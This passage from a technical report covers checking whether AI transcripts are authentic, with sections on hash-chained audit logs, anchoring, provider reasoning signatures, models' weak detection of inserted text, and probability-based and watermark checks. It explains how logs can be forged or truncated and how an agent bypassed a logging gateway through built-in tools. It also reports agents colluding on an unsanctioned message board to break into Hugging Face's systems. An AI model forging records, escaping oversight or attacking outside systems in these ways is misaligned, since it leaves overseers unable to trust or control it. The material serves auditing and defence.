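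SHA-256 uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce the valid chain in the last row. An auditor can detect the change only by comparing that chain's latest hash, b326, with a copy of the original hash, 68bb, that the editor could not alter.

Removing the last entries is even easier because the editor doesn't have to recompute any hashes. If the editor deletes entries 3 and 4, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. An outside note that the log had reached entry 4 with hash 68bb would expose the deletion. If the latest outside note covered only entry 3, the editor could delete entry 4 undetected.

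### Keys and outside copies

A logger can sign *h*ᵢ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because *h*ᵢ depends on all the earlier entries, one signature covers the log up to that point. A database administrator who lacks the key therefore can't rewrite those entries undetected, but an intruder who finds the key on the logging machine can. The signature also doesn't reveal whether someone has removed entries after *h*ᵢ.

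A message authentication code (MAC) takes less computation than a digital signature, but the writer and the checker share one secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limitation in *aiAuthZ*, which describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls. Because the gateway holds its users' keys, its records can serve as evidence for the operator but not for an outside judge who distrusts the operator.

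Forward security protects old entries even if an intruder later steals the current key. In a simple scheme, the logger computes a MAC *t*ᵢ for each entry and then changes the key:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ)

*K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ)

The logger authenticates each entry *i* with a key *K*ᵢ, computes the next key as *K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ), and then erases *K*ᵢ. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only *K*₅. To forge entry 2, the intruder would need *K*₂, and nobody can run H backwards to recover it. The auditor keeps *K*₁ on another machine and can recompute every key from it.

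The intruder can still forge entries from 5 onwards or cut off the end of the log. The scheme also doesn't protect against an operator who kept a copy of *K*₁. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) cites a related limit from a 1999 paper by Schneier and Kelsey: once an intruder fully controls the machine, no log can guarantee that new entries are true.

To guard against a dishonest operator, the logger regularly anchors the log by sending its latest hash to a place the operator cannot rewrite. The anchor reveals any later change to the entries before it, including their removal, and shows that the log existed by then. Entries written since the last anchor remain unprotected. An operator might also delay an anchor deliberately, so someone has to watch for late ones.

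Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to anchor the log. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. Parties that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time, or a transparency log, which is a public append-only list. A public blockchain is mainly worth using when the parties don't agree on anyone to trust. Most transcript audits probably don't need one, since sending the latest hash to the auditor every few minutes would protect against the same threat.

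### The audit chain in aiAuthZ

aiAuthZ checks who sent each user message and whether that person may make the tool calls that follow. It runs on a host for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent cannot edit the log. Each authentication result and each tool decision adds a row with a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The row's hash covers the previous hash, the sequence number and a standard JSON form of the row's main fields, as in the formula above.

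The verification function recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break as one of three kinds:

- A sequence gap means that a row number is missing.
- A predecessor mismatch means that the previous hash stored in a row differs from the hash of the row before it.
- A row hash mismatch means that a row's fields no longer give its stored hash.

In the four-entry example, changing only record 2 would cause a row hash mismatch at row 2. If the editor also replaced that row's hash, the function would report a predecessor mismatch at row 3.

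Another function returns the latest hash for the operator to store elsewhere. aiAuthZ can't store it there itself, and Kodathala warns that if the operator doesn't, a privileged user could rewrite the whole table undetected. The software passes all 58 of its tests, including tests for edits and deletions in the chain. These tests check that the code works as designed but don't measure how well it would resist a skilled intruder.

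The chain records permissions and decisions, not the assistant's text. To protect transcript provenance, a developer would have to add a row for each generation trace and each declared edit. The row could contain a fingerprint of the trace, with the full text stored separately.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder logs each agent action with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
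- the policy checks
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources and environment behind it
- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task

It deliberately omits the model's reasoning. It records proposed actions rather than complete replies, so using it for reconciliation would also require generation traces.

The recorder writes each event in a binary format that allows only one encoding of the same data, so a harmless difference in layout cannot change the hash. It then adds three layers of protection:

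1. A hash chain links each event to the one before it.
2. A Merkle tree covers each batch of events, 100 in the main tests. The recorder hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the Merkle root, remains. Proving that an event belongs to a batch of 100 takes about seven other hashes instead of the other 99 events.
3. The recorder combines each root with the previous batch's value, *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), and anchors *R*ₜ on a public blockchain. Here *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*.

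Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each kind of attack by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. In a fork, the operator shows different people different continuations of the same log. Each row of the table adds a layer to the row above.

| Configuration | Edits and deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
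| Plain JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Structured events | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| Merkle batches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| Anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The chain missed only changes to the final event, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle layer caught those by comparing the event with the hash saved when the recorder closed the batch. This worked because the log's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so the final event was in a closed batch. If the log had ended at event 10,050, the last 50 events would presumably have lacked this protection. An intruder who controls the host could cut off the end of the log and its batch records, so the design requires a copy elsewhere.

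The structured fields also made the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for one policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search by field returned only the correct match.

### What chained records cost

Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, reports that a hash-chained action log takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, figures that Shah and Kathrotia's state-transfer paper cites. Based on the table in Agent Flight Recorder, these appear to be totals, although the paper describes them as added overhead. Plain JSON logging already takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. On 38 events from real coding runs, it added about 14 microseconds.

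These figures are medians. About one event in 100 takes roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder also closes a batch and signs the blockchain transaction. In production, Bindschaedler and colleagues would submit the transaction in the background.

Shah and Kathrotia also measured their own chained records, which averaged 524 bytes. For seven of their eight kinds of state transfer, the median recording time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds. For compaction, it was 81.6 microseconds because the software also compares identifiers before and after. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so even the compaction record would add less than 0.01% to the shortest call.

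Storage is more of a concern, mostly because of the logged text. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events take up about 51 MB. Generation traces with full prompts would take up far more space and take longer to hash than these short events.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation per anchor on a test network, then assumed prices for it. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of events would be unanchored at any time. Batches of ten would reduce that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

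### Approvals and records from several organisations

A log of one run may not show who chose the model or changed its instructions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that covers a model's whole lifecycle, from training data to deployment and incidents. It includes human decisions such as approvals and waivers, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. In one scenario, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The record would show which model version and prompt template were live at the time, and who had approved them.

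The design has three layers, in which software and people produce events, an append-only store links them in a hash chain, and auditors verify and search the result. Each writer or organisation can sign its events, and operators can add outside timestamps or write-once storage. Organisations that cannot share their logs can publish a signed pointer to an event, along with hashes and other fields that are safe to disclose. A model provider could use such a pointer to let an auditor connect a customer's trace to the provider's record without revealing all of it.

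The accompanying Python library writes one JSON event per line and starts its hash chain from the fixed value "GENESIS". Its verifier reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred. Removing the last lines of a plain hash chain leaves a valid chain, so replaying it cannot confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues say it can. To detect such a truncation, the auditor needs the expected number of events or the latest hash from a separate source.

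The library's component for deployed models logs hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. Matching transcripts to the log would also require the full text.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Logs often contain personal data that an organisation must eventually delete, but deleting a whole row would break the chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by storing the content in encrypted columns and computing the row's hash from a digest of the content. When a row's retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted columns, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The digest and the row's hash stay, so the chain can still be verified. If another copy of the text turns up, an auditor can check it against the digest.

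A digest can still reveal short or predictable content. Someone who suspects that a deleted field contained a phone number could hash every possible number and look for a match. Hashing with a key prevents this as long as the key stays secret, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest it for identifiers in audit records. Clearing the live database leaves any backups intact, and whoever holds the gateway's master key could presumably still decrypt them.

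Agent Flight Recorder can delete content by destroying keys. It derives a key for each event from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to selected events without exposing the rest. But deleting one event's key leaves the content recoverable if the software can derive the key again, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key material. By the same reasoning, the software could derive a deleted batch key again from the master secret. A separate random key for each entry seems simpler where individual messages may need deleting. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

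### What providers' signatures cover

Some providers return signed or encrypted reasoning, but their checks on it don't prove that the model also wrote the visible reply.

Anthropic's older documentation describes the signature on a thinking block, its term for a block of Claude's reasoning, only as verifying that Claude generated it. On newer models, according to Anthropic, the API also checks the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block. Each thinking block also records the previous one, so removing one from the middle invalidates those after it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API enforces the check for all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it enforces the check for accounts created since 31 August 2026. The check is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train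 other models.

Once Claude has produced another thinking block, the check covers earlier visible assistant text, so changing an earlier reply invalidates that block. Until then, the newest reply apparently has no such protection, much like the final entry in a hash chain.

If a check fails, the API by default rejects the request and returns an error that identifies the first failing block. The caller can instead have the API drop that block and all later thinking blocks. The request then succeeds with the edited text still in the history, and the response lists what the API dropped. If the caller removes all the thinking blocks before sending the request, the API has nothing to check.

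A successful check doesn't prove that Claude wrote the visible text. If a caller includes a hand-written assistant message in the first request, Claude's first thinking block depends on a history that already contains that message, and later checks pass as long as the caller leaves it there.

The API also runs the check only when someone sends it the conversation. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, if the request comes from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without an error. An outside auditor would therefore need the original account holder's help. Saving each request and response during the run is more practical. If the API was enforcing the check and accepted a request without dropping anything, that is evidence that the history before the latest thinking block had not changed since Claude produced that block.

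Google's check is narrower. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models require a signature on the first function call in each step of the current turn, and the API returns an error if it is missing. The API does not validate earlier turns or require signatures on visible text, so someone could edit that text without triggering an error. Google also documents an exception for function calls that its API did not generate, so acceptance does not prove where a call came from.

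OpenAI's API schema, quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, describes the encrypted field as the content of the reasoning item. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in an incident report on the routing software LiteLLM, reproduce the error that OpenAI returns when one organisation sends back reasoning created under another. This shows that OpenAI ties the reasoning to an organisation, but it doesn't establish that the check covers the visible reply.

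### False and missing records

A hash chain preserves whatever the software wrote, true or false. If a harness inserts "I have not changed any files" as an assistant message and logs it at once, the chain will still verify. Only reconciliation would show that no generation produced the message.

The chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged, either. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ with two agent runtimes whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still enabled. The model carried out the sensitive action through those tools without going through the gateway, so the gateway's log had no entry for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals. They suggest running the recording gateway in a trusted execution environment, hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make the gateway harder to bypass, but not impossible.

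An auditor should verify the chain against an outside copy before matching the transcript to the traces. If the chain is intact, a mismatch cannot come from later changes to the anchored traces. This check does not establish that the traces were accurate and complete when the software wrote them, which is a particular concern if the same party controlled the harness and the recorder.

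## What can be detected when no generation trace was kept?

Without a generation trace, an auditor can ask the model whether it wrote a message, or recompute how likely the model was to write it. If the developers watermarked the model's output during generation, the auditor can also check for the watermark. These methods can help with long, distinctive messages but are almost useless for a reply like "Done.", and they usually give weaker evidence than a recorded output.

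### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

In their study of prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues tested how often a model notices assistant text that it did not generate in the current conversation:

1. GPT-5 wrote everyday preference questions, such as whether to choose indie games or blockbuster games. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,527.
2. Each model answered every question in seven wordings. The researchers kept only the questions that it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.
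3. They inserted text that argued for one of the two options. The same model had written this text in a separate request.
4. The model continued the conversation. A final question asked whether all its earlier text was its own, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately.

The questions were deliberately trivial, because a model that rejects an inserted plan to steal data may be refusing the plan without detecting that someone else wrote it.

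The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual preference. The cues come from a separate analysis of the explanations Opus gave when it detected tampering.

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected when the text imitated the model's own replies | Most common cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 6% | Unusual structure (97% of explanations) |
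| First 25 words or so of the answer | 35% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (77%) |
| A complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (69%) |

Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about text that nobody had tampered with. A "not me" from this model is therefore worth following up, but a "me" is nearly worthless. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone inserted an earlier reply. At a detection rate of 9%, an answer of "me" lowers that chance only to

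(0.10 × 0.91) / (0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 1.00) ≈ 9.2%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the altered reasoning but also wrongly flagged 4.0% of its own earlier replies. In the earlier example of ten insertions among 100,000 messages, that rate would produce about 4,000 false flags. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

Opus 4.5 did much better with a stronger prompt. When Wang and colleagues let it reason before answering, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning. For complete earlier replies, letting it reason or explaining how prefill attacks work raised its balanced accuracy from near chance to between 69% and 72%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tampered cases the model flags and the share of untouched cases it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. If the model raised no false alarms, 70% would mean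 it detected 40% of the insertions.

The 95% figure probably overstates what Opus could do with an ordinary transcript. Wang and colleagues could not edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so they inserted reasoning into the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of a thinking block. Opus rarely writes that tag when answering a casual question, and it cited the tag or other odd structure in 97% of its explanations. An ordinary-looking inserted reply would not contain these clues.

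A forger can also remove the stylistic clues. When Wang and colleagues gave the model five of its own replies to imitate in writing the inserted text, detection fell to the levels in the table's third column. Anyone with access to the transcript has similar examples to copy. Making the style less like the model's own made insertions easier to detect, at least for Claude models. When another model reworded the text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it were 4.7 times as high. Opus also caught 93% of insertions rewritten in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek V3 caught none.

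### Models that accept or correct an inserted reply

A model can reject the content of an inserted message without noticing that someone inserted it. Wang and colleagues call such rejection "resistance". Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 49% of cases where its reasoning had been altered, often with a phrase like "actually" or "on reflection". Across all models and settings, resistance was almost uncorrelated with detection (*r* = 0.08).

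The gap grew on 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. With altered reasoning, resistance rose to 87%, but balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. When Opus objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. For example, after an inserted reply claimed that it was wrong to wake a niece for school, Opus reversed the answer and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

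That remark does not prove that Opus wrote the earlier reply, though an investigator could easily take it as a confession. Opus's only evidence was the transcript, which attributed the reply to Opus. Similarly, an agent's apology for deleting a file does not prove that the agent generated the command.

A model's failure to mention tampering also proves little about whether a turn was replaced. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in a conversation and asked 14 models to continue it, without warning them about the change. Every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of its continuations.

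### Detection in longer transcripts

Wang and colleagues also tested models on transcripts of agents doing seriously harmful things, such as copying a model's weights without permission. Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of these transcripts. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they couldn't measure false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all of the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful runs, so it would have received an excellent score on a test without controls.

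The researchers also generated 17,835 harmless transcripts covering coding, other agent tasks and ordinary chats. They asked each model about its own transcripts and other models', using four versions of the question. On coding tasks, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% with one version and 52% with another that invited it to reason first, although reasoning had helped in the preference test. On chats, its balanced accuracy stayed between 50% and 56% with every version. GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding. Before relying on such answers, an auditor would have to test the same model with the same question and kind of transcript.

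Some answers depended on clues that had little to do with authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The hidden tags that Inspect added when it reloaded messages were another such clue. They contained message identifiers from OpenAI's server, and a person could see them only in the raw request, not in Inspect's viewer. Removing them lowered Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat logs from 34% to 10%. On coding tasks, the rate rose from 43% to 51%, a difference of only four transcripts. An auditor who questions a model about a stored conversation should therefore read the raw request first, because the auditing software may have added the clue.

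The experiment with 14 models allows a fairer comparison because they all received the same 198 conversations. Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one in about 80% of random pairs. The figure was 66% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4.1 Mini, which is worse than chance. The original turns came from public datasets, so the models were mostly looking for text that did not fit the rest of the conversation, not recognising their own writing. An auditor could use a strong model this way on a transcript from any source. This method would be less useful for finding an edited sentence, because Opus 4.6 was poor at identifying which sentences in a turn were foreign.

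The newest Claude and GPT models that the researchers tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and later ones may do better or worse.

### Changes to a model's reasoning

Open-weight models let researchers edit the actual reasoning instead of imitating it in the visible reply. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 reasoning model. The models worked on difficult mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The researchers made six kinds of change:

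- inserting one irrelevant step
- removing one step
- deleting the second half
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing everything
- replacing the reasoning with another model's

In the main detection tests, half of the samples were altered, and the models were told that their reasoning might have been changed. Their accuracy was usually a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often the difference was not statistically significant. On two of the three question sets, the models mostly failed to notice even when half the reasoning had been deleted. Without the warning, they performed at chance.

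The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that any ability the models have comes from spotting abnormal reasoning in general. This fits the results for inserted steps. When they told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step and asked where, accuracy on the general knowledge questions ranged from 42.5% to 89.5%. For a removed or paraphrased step, accuracy was in the low single digits. In a related detection test, making the inserted step relevant to the problem reduced accuracy to well below chance.

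### How far the two studies disagree

The results look further apart than they are because the studies report different measures. With no false alarms, the 9–35% detection rate for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 55–68%. Napa and colleagues altered half of their samples, so their accuracy of a little over 50% for the open models can be compared directly with that range.

Sample size accounts for some of the remaining difference. Napa and colleagues used 200 of the general knowledge questions. With a sample that small, an accuracy of 55% would not be significantly above chance, so Opus's result for complete earlier replies would have failed the same test.

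The choice of models probably matters most. The open-weight models that Wang and colleagues tested also detected almost nothing, and two of them came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families that Napa and colleagues used. The strongest results came from Claude models, which Napa and colleagues could not test because the services that run them do not accept edited reasoning.

The tasks differed too. An argument for the wrong computer game contradicts a stable preference, but a paraphrased step in a proof introduces no contradiction. The Claude models also had the visible tag as a clue. Both studies found that a model does worse when nobody mentions that tampering is possible.

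Findings on self-recognition conflict. Claude models detected insertions more often after another model had reworded them, which suggests some sensitivity to their own style. Napa and colleagues found no comparable advantage in reasoning. Models may recognise their replies better than their reasoning, or only some models may be able to recognise their own text. Nobody has run the same test on both groups of models, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

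### Models that misreport their own conversation

A model can also be wrong about a conversation that nobody has altered. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The model can restate the user's words with a different meaning, or it can lose track of its own part in the work.

In the first example, a frustrated user in a coding session said they needed to escape a loop today and would later build the work back into the framework and unify it. The model agreed and promised a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", turning a commitment the user had postponed into something to avoid. In the second example, the user and the model had written a document together. The user asked whether "we" were sneaking another section into the methodology, and the model replied that "you've been sneaking" theory into it.

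Bensen then showed the coding exchange to models from ten families and asked them to assess it. None identified the reversal without help. Several criticised the reply for other reasons, such as not asking enough questions.

This evidence is weak. Both examples come from Bensen's own sessions, and only the coding exchange was tested on other models. Bensen scored the answers alone and changed the prompts during the study. The proposed explanation also relies partly on models' statements about the error. The examples show that such mistakes occur, but not how often.

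A transcript may accurately record a model saying "you approved this yesterday" even though the user never approved it. An investigator should look for the approval in the user's own messages, and should be equally careful when a model denies its part in a decision.

### Recomputing the probability of a message

Someone who has the model's weights can run the model on the transcript and calculate how likely it was to write a particular message. Let *x* be the input and *y* the message, made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The log-probability of the message is

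log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*<ₜ)

where *y*<ₜ means the tokens before *y*ₜ. The model doesn't have to generate anything, because a single pass over the text gives the probability of every token.

The table shows invented probabilities for the first four tokens of "I have not changed any files", the inserted answer from the earlier example.

| Token in the message | Its probability | Most likely token at that point |
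|---|---|---|
| I | 0.98 | I |
| have | 0.60 | have |
| not | 0.03 | changed |
| changed | 0.90 | changed |

The meaning of the result depends on how the harness ran the model. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so it would have written "I have changed". The single word "not" is therefore strong evidence that the message did not come from this model with this input.

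The main complication is rounding, which can change the probabilities slightly when the hardware or the mix of requests processed together differs. If the two leading tokens had probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400, either could rank first in a rerun. An auditor should therefore ignore near ties and look for tokens in the transcript that were clearly less probable than the leading token.

A complete match under greedy decoding is also informative if the message is long. Suppose each token of another writer's text has an independent 70% chance of matching the model's first choice. A 40-token message would then match completely by chance less than once in a million times (0.7⁴⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷), while a two-token message would match 49% of the time.

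With ordinary sampling, the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so "not" would appear at that point in 3% of attempts. The whole four-token opening has a probability of about one in 63. That is unusual, but a run with hundreds of replies will contain many unusual openings.

A low total is no evidence of tampering on its own. There are so many ways to write a 200-token reply that any particular version is extremely improbable. The auditor has to ask whether the message is more surprising to the model than the model's own replies usually are. If *H*ₜ is the average surprise the model would expect at position *t*, and *V*ₜ is the variance of that surprise, a suitable score is

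*z* = Σₜ (−log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*<ₜ) − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ *V*ₜ)

For a long message that the model really sampled, *z* should usually lie between −2 and 2.

Suppose the expected surprise is 0.4 per token with a standard deviation of 0.8, and another writer's text averages 0.7. Over 100 tokens, the model's own text would total about 40, with a standard deviation of 8. The other writer's text would total 70, which gives *z* ≈ 3.8, high enough to investigate. Over ten tokens, the totals would be 4 and 7 with a standard deviation of 2.5, which gives *z* ≈ 1.2, too low to distinguish the two.

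If the auditor has a specific alternative in mind, such as a backup model, it is better to compare the two directly:

Λ = log *p*_A(*y* | *x*) − log *p*_B(*y* | *x*)

If model A has an average advantage of 0.1 per token, Λ reaches 10 after 100 tokens, and the text is about 22,000 times as probable under A as under B. This doesn't rule out a person or a third model as the source, since the calculation covers only the candidates the auditor chose.

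### What recomputation needs

The auditor needs the exact settings as well as the weights. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.988 and 0.012, making the less likely token about eight times rarer. An auditor who assumed the wrong temperature could therefore suspect a genuine reply or miss an inserted one.

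Some samplers exclude the least likely tokens. This makes the test stronger, because a clearly excluded token could not have come from the model. If the random seed was also recorded, the auditor can use it with the sampling software to reproduce the random choices and check each token almost as strictly as under greedy decoding.

Recomputing a model's attention from a finished transcript depends on having the exact input. Attention is the weight the model gives each earlier token while processing the next. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) compared a model's attention during generation with the attention recomputed from the finished text. On 36 turns from Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference was negligible, and both calculations ranked the earlier turns identically. Without the system prompt, the three highest-ranked turns stayed the same in only 0.0% and 8.3% of cases on the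 paper's two benchmarks.

This experiment used one small model and measured attention, not token probabilities, but it suggests that recomputation can be very accurate with the full input and badly wrong without it. Du and colleagues also got a close match when they recomputed log-probabilities, but they had captured the original tokens. An auditor with only a transcript may lack the system prompt, the tool definitions and any record of compaction.

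Retokenization drift can cause a false alarm too, because an auditor without the original token IDs may calculate the probability of a token sequence the model never sampled. Such cases are uncommon, but a single token can make the strict test for greedy decoding fail.

Edits elsewhere in the transcript also affect the result. If someone rewrote message 5, a genuine message 6 may look improbable because it answered the original version. If the auditor has both versions of message 5, comparing the probability of message 6 after each could help show which version the model received.

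Even a perfect result from recomputation shows only that the model could plausibly have written the text. A forger with access to the model can give it the same input, generate several replies and insert the most convenient one. Recomputation cannot distinguish that reply from the one the model gave during the run, so only a record made at the time can establish what the model wrote.

Customers of a commercial model would need the provider's help to run these tests. Whoever runs them should first measure their error rate on replies known to come from the same model and server, especially if the result could be used against someone.

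### Why generating the reply again is a poor test

One might rerun the model to see whether it writes the same thing. Tang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to regenerate the assistant turns in existing conversations, though for a different purpose. They were testing Tokengeist, which traces a claim in a model's answer back to the earlier messages it depends on, and they wanted conversations that the tracing model had written itself.

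Two models each had up to eight attempts to produce an equivalent of each tool call. They succeeded for between 44.1% and 50.8% of calls, although neither had written the originals, many of which came from GPT-4.1. The task may leave only one sensible thing to do, so reproducing a call is weak evidence of authorship. Failing to reproduce it is also weak evidence of tampering, because another attempt could have matched.

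The way Tang and colleagues handled failures is a good example for auditors. When no attempt was acceptable, they kept the recorded turn so that the conversation still made sense, but marked it as not model-generated. They then tested Tokengeist only on claims whose whole chain of sources came from the model. An auditor could similarly mark every assistant turn of doubtful origin, so that later readers know which turns to discount.

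Tokengeist does not check who wrote a turn. It treats everything under the assistant role as generated by the model and traces each of those turns to earlier ones. If someone had inserted the statement "The user approved the deletion" into an assistant turn, Tokengeist could find that a later action depended on it. But it would then search earlier messages for the statement's source, even though the statement came from outside the conversation.

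### Signals placed in the text during generation

A developer who expects the logs to disappear can put evidence of origin in the text itself. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method called Implicit Execution Tracing for systems in which several agents contribute to one output. Each agent has a secret key, and an auditor holds a registry of all the keys. The method works as follows:

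1. The agent's key and the last few tokens determine a shuffled order for the model's vocabulary.
2. The software slightly raises or lowers each token's score according to a pattern that depends on the key.
3. The agent samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities.
4. The auditor later repeats the shuffle for each token in the text and looks up the token's value in each agent's pattern.

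The agent whose key was used should have higher values on average. Because one token reveals very little, the auditor averages the values over a window of *w* tokens:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

Here *x*ⱼ(*a*) is the value of token *j* for agent *a*. A lasting change in which agent leads, or in the size of its lead, suggests a boundary between two agents' text.

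Detection is much more reliable on longer text. Suppose the correct key gives an average value of 0.2, a wrong key gives 0, and single values have a standard deviation of 1. Over 25 tokens, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the signal is only one standard deviation above zero. Over 400 tokens, it is four. These numbers are invented, but for any such method the signal, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the length.

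Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations with four to six agents and assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the correct agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had only the text to work from, assigned less than 33% correctly. Two older watermarking methods adapted to the same task reached up to 84%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a keyed signal, although the new method was better at recovering the order of the agents. The signal did not significantly change accuracy in solving arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

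They also tested whether the signal could help find the agent responsible for a failure. With the agents' names removed from the transcripts, three existing methods identified the right agent at most 4% of the time. Names recovered from the signal raised this to between 21% and 25%, still well below the 33% to 54% with the original names.

As described, the method assigns each stretch of text to the known agent with the highest score, even if a person wrote it. To find inserted turns, an auditor would have to set a minimum score and treat anything below it as unexplained. The accuracy figures do not measure how well that would work. A low score could also mean that the text was too short, was paraphrased, or came from a model without the signal. Tool calls may be particularly difficult, because a small adjustment rarely changes a token that is already almost certain.

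By contrast, if someone copies a long reply from one part of a run into another, the copy keeps nearly all of its signal. The auditor would correctly identify the agent but would not detect that the reply was in the wrong place.

The method also requires every agent to cooperate and the keys to stay secret. Anyone who has an agent's key can produce text with that agent's signal, so a harness operator who holds the keys could forge a reply. Nian and colleagues exclude deliberate forgery and removal of the signal from their scope. The method is therefore better suited to honest organisations that expect to lose their logs than to a dispute in which one side may have altered the transcript.

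## What can reconciliation not prove in an investigation?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, describes what three outside investigators could establish from records that OpenAI gave them.

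The investigators mostly matched messages on the board to tool calls in transcripts, rather than assistant messages to generation traces, but they ran into much the same limits.

### How the investigators got their transcripts

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the internal research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from the shorter period.

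OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

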